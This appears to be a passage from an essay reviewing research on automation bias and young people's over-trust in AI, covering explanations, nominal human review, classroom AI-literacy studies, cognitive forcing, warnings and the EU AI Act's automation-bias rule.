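A student who preferred her teacher's grade to the algorithm's may not have known how her teacher chose it. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested whether people overrate their understanding of human decisions. In each of three experiments, about 400 adults recruited online considered a person or an algorithm making the same kind of decision. Some immediately rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Others first had to explain it in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

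| Decision | Human, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, rated at once | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants' video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding without first trying to explain the decision thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. Among those who tried to explain it first, the ratings were almost equal. Trying to explain the decision lowered ratings by 2.13 points for the judge and 0.93 for the algorithm, so people had overrated their understanding of both, and of the judge by far more.

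Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to projection, in which people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another person does it in much the same way. In a further experiment, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist. Their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist then fell by only 0.36 points when they tried to explain the diagnosis, compared with 1.06 among people who had not listed differences. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion about medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 people, and concluded that it contributes to people's reluctance to use medical AI.

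This poses two problems for the argument. First, the argument relies on human review as a standard that reveals what machines lack, but people may prefer human decisions partly because they wrongly think they understand them. Second, projection does not depend on having met a human reviewer. A girl who has only ever had programs mark her essays could still imagine how she would mark one, and feel that a teacher's mark would make more sense. She might then want human review without having experienced it. Both points assume that teenagers project as adults do, which these experiments did not test.

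Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, suggests that people can also trust a judge because becoming one takes years of competition, which is some evidence of ability. A record of good decisions could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way. Kandul (2023) similarly notes that people can predict an AI's performance from its past accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A student deciding how far to trust a marking program could find figures on how often teachers had overturned its marks more useful than a paragraph of reasons for each mark.

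### Explanations and checks that mislead

Explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) asked adults to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve their results. In Teng's trial, the medical students who read misleading explanations also did much worse than those who read none, but the explanations were the only advice they received.

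An explanation helps most when checking it is much easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. How much participants over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation, and how much they were paid for being right. A pupil can check the working of a multiplication line by line, but to check a chatbot's explanation of why a treaty failed, she may need to know as much history as she would to write it herself.

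Past explanations could therefore make young people either more or less critical of new ones. A girl who has found mistakes in a chatbot's working may have learned to read the next explanation critically, while another who has read hundreds without finding a mistake may assume an answer is right simply because it comes with reasons. The experiments by Bansal and Vasconcelos varied whether people saw an explanation, not how many they had seen before, so the results do not show which effect is more common.

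Human checks can also mislead users who overestimate how many errors they catch. Suppose a program marks 100 essays and gets 90 right. A teacher then reviews every mark but corrects only three of the ten errors, which raises accuracy to 93%. A pupil who assumes the teacher caught every error will believe the marks are 100% accurate, so she over-trusts them by seven percentage points. If nobody had checked the marks, and she had known this and that the program was 90% accurate, her trust would have matched their accuracy.

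Write r for the program's accuracy, c for the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and b for the share that the user believes the reviewer catches. For a user who knows r,

over-trust = (1 − r) × (b − c)

In the example, this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.07. The check creates over-trust whenever b is larger than c, even though it makes the marks more accurate.

Reviewers may catch few errors because they are prone to automation bias themselves, as Dratsch's radiologists were. They may also have too little time. A teacher who signs off 100 essays in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Kandul points out that people can control an AI effectively only if they can foresee its output well enough to detect its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that assign a person to check an algorithm. He argued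 that people generally cannot do the checking these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security.

A young person whose only experience of human review is a signature at the bottom of the page might trust machines more because of it. Experience of human checks would probably protect her from over-trust only if she had seen a check change a result.

### Teachers, parents and other human reviewers

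Most young people have seen a person change a decision. A teacher may add two marks to a test after a pupil points out a mistake, or a parent may shorten a punishment after hearing the other side. The younger Canadians, aged 13 and 14, often talked about parents who block apps, limit screen time and teach children about algorithms. Most teenagers therefore probably have some idea of what an explanation or an appeal is.

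A defender of the argument could reply that these people mostly review one another's decisions, or the child's. A father who blocks an app has not overruled a particular recommendation in its feed, and a teacher who re-marks an essay has usually corrected another teacher or herself. Pupils may not connect this kind of review with machines. If they don't, they lack experience of people overruling machines. That gap is narrower than the one the argument describes and might be easier to fill. A teacher could fill some of it by overruling a plagiarism program's result in front of the class.

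### Varying the experience itself

Neither the youth studies nor these experiments on explanations varied how much oversight people had previously experienced and then measured their trust in a new system. To test this, a program could mark pupils' short homework exercises for a term, with the same errors planted for everyone. Researchers would randomly assign pupils to one of five groups.

| Group | What pupils experience |
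|---|---|
| No oversight | The wrong marks stand and nobody mentions them |
| Explanations | The wrong marks stand, but the program gives a reason for every mark |
| Working human review | A teacher reviews the marks and corrects the errors |
| Nominal human review | A teacher signs off every mark and changes nothing |
| Automatic correction | The program announces and corrects the same errors itself |

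The last group is necessary because a teacher who corrects a mark also reveals that the program failed. Manzey's experiments suggest that seeing failures can make people more careful, so comparing working human review with no oversight would mix this effect with the effect of the review itself. Pupils in the automatic-correction group see every failure but no human reviewer.

The next term, all the pupils would use a different program that marks their work and answers questions, again with planted errors. It would offer no explanations or reviews, but pupils could write to its operators. Researchers would record which pupils asked unprompted for reasons or for a person, how many wrong and right marks each pupil disputed, and how many wrong answers each pupil followed. They would also ask each pupil to estimate the program's accuracy. They would keep the marks out of school records to avoid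 the problem with the A-level protests, and would reveal the errors at the end.

If experience of human review protects people by itself, pupils who had it should dispute more wrong marks than pupils who saw automatic corrections, but no more right ones. They should also follow fewer of the program's wrong answers. If signatures create false assurance, the nominal-review group should rate the new program as more accurate than the group with no oversight does.

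Researchers would also need to ask pupils who let a wrong mark stand whether they thought it was right. Those who thought it was wrong could say whether they expected a complaint to achieve anything, which would help distinguish resignation from not caring about the mark.

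## Ways to give young users the missing comparison

A teacher who corrects a marking program's errors in front of the class gives pupils something to compare the program with. Schools, parents, software companies and lawmakers have tried or proposed other remedies, including lessons on how chatbots fail, practice in checking answers, screens that make people answer before seeing the program's answer, warnings, and legal duties. Some of these give a comparison mostly to the adults in charge rather than to young users. A remedy should lead young people to follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

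### Reading about ChatGPT's mistakes

A short text is the easiest lesson to give. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one on 36 Estonian students aged 18 or 19 in their last year of school. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, read how ChatGPT generates text, where it goes wrong (with screenshots of real errors) and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The first group spent an average of 4.3 minutes on their text, and the second group spent 0.9 minutes on theirs.

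Each student then worked through eight maths puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger. ChatGPT's answer appeared under each puzzle, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four other options.

| | Read about ChatGPT's flaws | Read a general introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

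Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. But with so few students, the first row is consistent with anything from a fall in over-reliance of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the experiment does not rule out that the text helped a good deal. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

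The text seems to have made students more reluctant to use ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. Those who read about its flaws rejected wrong answers 14.5 points more often than right ones, compared with 25 points in the other group. Some of this reluctance may have been a wish to solve the puzzle themselves rather than distrust. Students were asked whether they would use ChatGPT's recommendation, and someone who had just read about using it wisely might have said no for that reason.

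Students who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. They chose it in 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In one puzzle, Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his is 10 minutes slow, but it is 5 minutes fast. When Tiit believes it is 12:00, what time does Leo think it is? Tiit's clock must show 12:05, so the real time is 12:15. Leo's clock then shows 12:20, and he adds 10 minutes to get 12:30. ChatGPT went wrong at the first step, calculating that Tiit's clock showed 11:55. Half the students accepted its answer, and only one of the 18 who rejected it found the right time.

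If students who had read about ChatGPT's flaws were as good as the others at replacing the wrong answers they rejected, the lesson would have lowered the number of puzzles they solved from about 3.8 to about 3.2 out of eight.

Students could have spotted some of ChatGPT's errors without solving the problem themselves. In a puzzle about weighing objects, its working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion. Students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations did not report learning significantly more about those limitations than the other group, perhaps because they already knew that it makes mistakes. If so, they needed practice in spotting its mistakes more than information about them.

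### Practising on a chatbot's answers

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer and more practical lesson at a French middle school. Their analysis covers 116 students, mostly aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop and 40 had not. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Students discussed flawed answers together, then worked in small groups, each with a goal and a first prompt. The groups predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot, judged the answer against the goal, and revised the prompt if necessary.

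Two days later, the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot and suggested prompts, much as in the earlier study by Abdelghani and colleagues. Half the prompts were underspecified, leaving out information the chatbot needed. The workshop had not covered any of these problems.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
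| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted fewer bad prompts and about as many good ones, which looks like better judgement and not just general reluctance. However, chance could easily explain both the contrast between the first two rows and the difference between the groups on an overall measure of how well students told good prompts from bad ones.

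The follow-up questions are stronger evidence. Students in the workshop group were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question when a poor prompt had probably produced a poor answer. In that group, but not in the other, students who did this more often also wrote better final answers. The workshop may therefore have taught students what to ask as well as when to be dissatisfied with an answer.

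Asking again also gives a student a second answer to compare with the first. In Hsee's experiments, people were much better at judging a hard-to-evaluate quality when they saw two options side by side. A vague explanation of why ice floats may seem adequate until the student sees a fuller one below it.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable rather than assigning students at random. The two groups had similar opinions of AI beforehand, but nobody measured their ability in science. An unusually good science teacher in one class could account for part of the difference between the groups. The researchers also analyzed the results as if each student had joined the workshop separately. They tested the students too soon to show whether the habits lasted.

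None of the figures is an over-reliance rate. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, and the test was mostly about vague answers rather than false ones. A student could ask three good follow-up questions and still believe a false reply to each. The two classroom studies therefore don't contradict each other.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Text read alone for about 4 minutes | Two-hour workshop with practice |
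| Students | 36, aged 18–19 | 116, mostly aged 13–15 |
| Assignment | Random, by student | By class, to fit the timetable |
| Test | Straight after the lesson | Two days later |
| Problem with the chatbot's answers | Half were false | Many were vague or incomplete |

Any of these differences could explain the results, so the results don't establish that practice works and reading doesn't. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students to the text, the workshop or neither, then giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

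Parents can also help children practice checking answers at home. *Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a tip sheet from the American research institute Brookings, suggests that parents and children aged 10 to 14 ask a chatbot a factual question, such as how to find the area of a trapezoid, and then look for a credible source that confirms the answer. A child who only ever uses a chatbot lacks this comparison, but the tip sheet gives no evidence that the exercise changes what children do later.

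The exercise could even increase a child's trust. If a chatbot gets 98% of such questions right, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten checks will turn up no mistakes. The child would learn, correctly, that the chatbot is good at trapezoids, and might then trust it about the history of her town. Parents would do better to include a question they know the chatbot gets wrong. Brookings also advises children to check AI's information against at least three other reliable sources before using it, but a child who did this every time would have little reason to ask the chatbot.

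### Answering before the machine does

A teacher or a software company can make students commit to their own answer before they see the chatbot's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think a decision through instead of automatically accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Other versions involve delaying the machine's answer or asking the user why it might be wrong.

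A student who answers each question before seeing the chatbot's answer has her own unaided attempt to compare with it. How much she learns from the comparison depends on how good she is at the task. Suppose the chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. Suppose also that the student is equally likely to be right whether or not the chatbot is, and that she never makes the same mistake as the chatbot. She will disagree with all 20 of its wrong answers, but also with its right answers to any questions she got wrong.

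| Student's accuracy alone | Disagreements with the chatbot | Share in which the chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 22% |
| 60% | 52 | 38% |
| 90% | 28 | 71% |

When the strongest student disagrees with the chatbot, she has good reason to suspect it is wrong. The weakest student disagrees with almost all of its answers, so answering first hardly helps her find its mistakes. The student in the middle should check when she disagrees, rather than simply keep her own answer, because the chatbot is right in most of these cases. Answering first works best for someone who already has some practice at the task, and it cannot replace that practice.

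The evidence from adults is mixed. In Agudo's experiments, people judging a defendant's guilt deferred less to an AI when they made their own judgement first, as did physicians in Xu's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites other research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may well include students who copy their homework from a chatbot.

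People can also commit to an answer and then abandon it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 American adults answer hard reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, then showed them GPT-4o advice that was right or wrong at random and let them change their answers. Some participants saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with low-confidence words highlighted, or as an argument for an answer that was left unstated. The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

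| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Even after answering for themselves, people who saw plain advice switched to the wrong answer more than half the time. But only 36% of first answers were right, so many people were switching from one wrong answer to another. Nobody saw the advice before answering, so the experiment cannot show how much answering first helped.

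All three changes reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it did not do so in a second task, where people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In that task, people whose advice left out the number took almost twice as long, relative to their first attempt, as people given plain advice. None of the changes made participants' final answers significantly more accurate.

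These participants were adults with an average age of 43.5 and earned a bonus for right answers. Direct tests on teenagers seem to be lacking. A fourteen-year-old who wants to finish her homework could type anything into the box to make the chatbot's answer appear, and would then have no real attempt to compare it with. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also notes that stricter forms of forcing improve decisions but make a system less pleasant to use. In a school, students might switch to an ordinary chatbot on their phones.

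### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A warning is much quicker than a workshop and less annoying than a compulsory first attempt. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In their first experiment, 175 university students with an average age of 18.5 played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They had to decide whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong about ten of them, all with the same 40:60 mix of colours.

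One group of students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone later classified more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often students misclassified pictures that had the mix of colours the AI got wrong.

| What students read | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
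| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy. The averages fit this conclusion, but the difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between the first and third groups in the later part of the task with the AI, when the uninformed students were following its mistakes more often.

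The warning does not seem to have worked by correcting students' beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The AI's true error rate was 16.7%. Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated it at 22.3% on average, while those who had read that 20% of recommendations were wrong estimated it at 27.3%, which was further off. Like Skitka's students with their flight aid, the uninformed group underestimated the AI's accuracy and still followed it too often. The warning may instead have worked by reminding students to look at the picture.

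A vaguer warning also reduced errors. In the second experiment, 198 adults with an average age of 30.6 did a similar task. Those who read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes went on to misclassify about 17% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who read only that AI can help to reduce human error. In a third experiment, a warning gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

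In these experiments, warnings did not make people noticeably worse at classifying the pictures the AI got right. But the Estonian students who had read about ChatGPT's flaws rejected far more of its right answers. One likely reason is that the pictures were easy to check. Vicente and Matute made participants practise first and excluded anyone who failed, so everyone could tell which colour was more common if a warning prompted them to look. The Estonian students often couldn't solve the puzzles, and a warning couldn't give them the skill to do so.

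Warnings don't always work, even with simple images. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of an AI's advice while they classified images. The AI's advice became worse for part of the experiment. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the psychologists' research centre, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and, if anything, tended to make their performance worse. But participants did notice the AI's growing number of errors, and their trust fell and did not fully recover when the advice improved. In this case, seeing the failures had more effect than being told to expect them, much as in the Berlin experiments in which students saw a diagnostic program fail during training.

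Vicente and Matute's second task took about 14 minutes, whereas a student might use the same chatbot for years. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer, including correct ones. A reminder that appeared only on questions where the chatbot often fails would be more informative, but the company would first have to know which questions those are.

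### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Companies that provide these systems must enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

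Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes education systems used to decide who gets into a school or university, evaluate students' learning, judge what level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. A program that marks essays for a final grade would normally count as high-risk, but a chatbot that a student chooses to help with her homework would not, although it could if her school used it to mark her work.

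These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them in July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, they are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 makes the company that builds a system responsible for automation bias that the company only partly causes. The company designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the school decides how many essays a teacher must review and how long she has. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose competent, trained overseers and support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these organisations should still share the duty to make overseers aware of it.

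Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that companies will try to comply by putting a notice about automation bias in the manual, and they argue that the law should demand measures that actually reduce the bias. The experiments on warnings support their argument. A notice might help a teacher who has time to read each essay, but it would do little for one who has to approve a hundred marks in a morning.

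It would also be hard to prove that a school or company had broken the rule. A teacher who approves one wrong mark may have been careless or may have judged it correct, so a court would usually need evidence from many decisions. It would also need to know which marks were wrong, but two good teachers can disagree about an essay. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of oversight instead, for example by checking the recorded times of decisions for signs that the overseer was not paying attention.

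Pressure to avoid automation bias could also make overseers reject too many correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a company could protect itself by encouraging this, while the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about would bear the consequences. A teacher who wants to show that they don't just accept the program's output could deny a student a mark she deserved.

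### What the student learns from oversight

Article 14 concerns the overseer's judgement, not the student's. The duties in Article 26 fall on organisations, not on someone using a chatbot at home for her own purposes, and nobody has to oversee the answers she receives. Even at school, a teacher could check every mark so well that students never see an error, which might make them trust the program more. So the objection that such duties burden adults without making young people better at judging machines is largely right.

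But better oversight can reduce over-trust even if a student's judgement does not improve. In the earlier example, a pupil assumed that her teacher caught all ten of a marking program's errors. The teacher caught only three, so the pupil over-trusted her marks by seven percentage points. If better training and more time let the teacher catch six, the marks become more accurate and fairer, and the pupil over-trusts them by only four points. The teacher's training won't help with a system that nobody checks, if the pupil assumes that someone is catching its errors.

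While lawmakers were considering the Act, the European Parliament warned in an opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". This is close to the argument from missing experience. The Parliament called for training and meaningful oversight. The final Act no longer explains the risk in this way, and its duty to make overseers aware of their bias does not give other people practice.

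Young people might gain more of the missing experience by using their legal rights. Under Article 86 of the Act, people significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. As Vicente and Matute mention, EU data protection law also protects people from important decisions made solely by automated means. In its 2021 policy guidance on AI, UNICEF called for age-appropriate descriptions of AI and ways to seek redress. A student who asked for an explanation and got her mark changed would learn that the program can be wrong and that a person can overrule it. Students who have never heard of these rights, or who have given up on complaining, would not get that experience.

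Schools could reach those students too by showing them the results of oversight without waiting for them to ask. An essay might come back with the program's mark, the teacher's mark and a sentence explaining any difference. This would take little extra time if the teacher had already reviewed the mark, and students would see the program's failures alongside a human check. Schools should also do this for essays on which the teacher agreed with the program, because students who saw only corrections would think the program was wrong far more often than it was.
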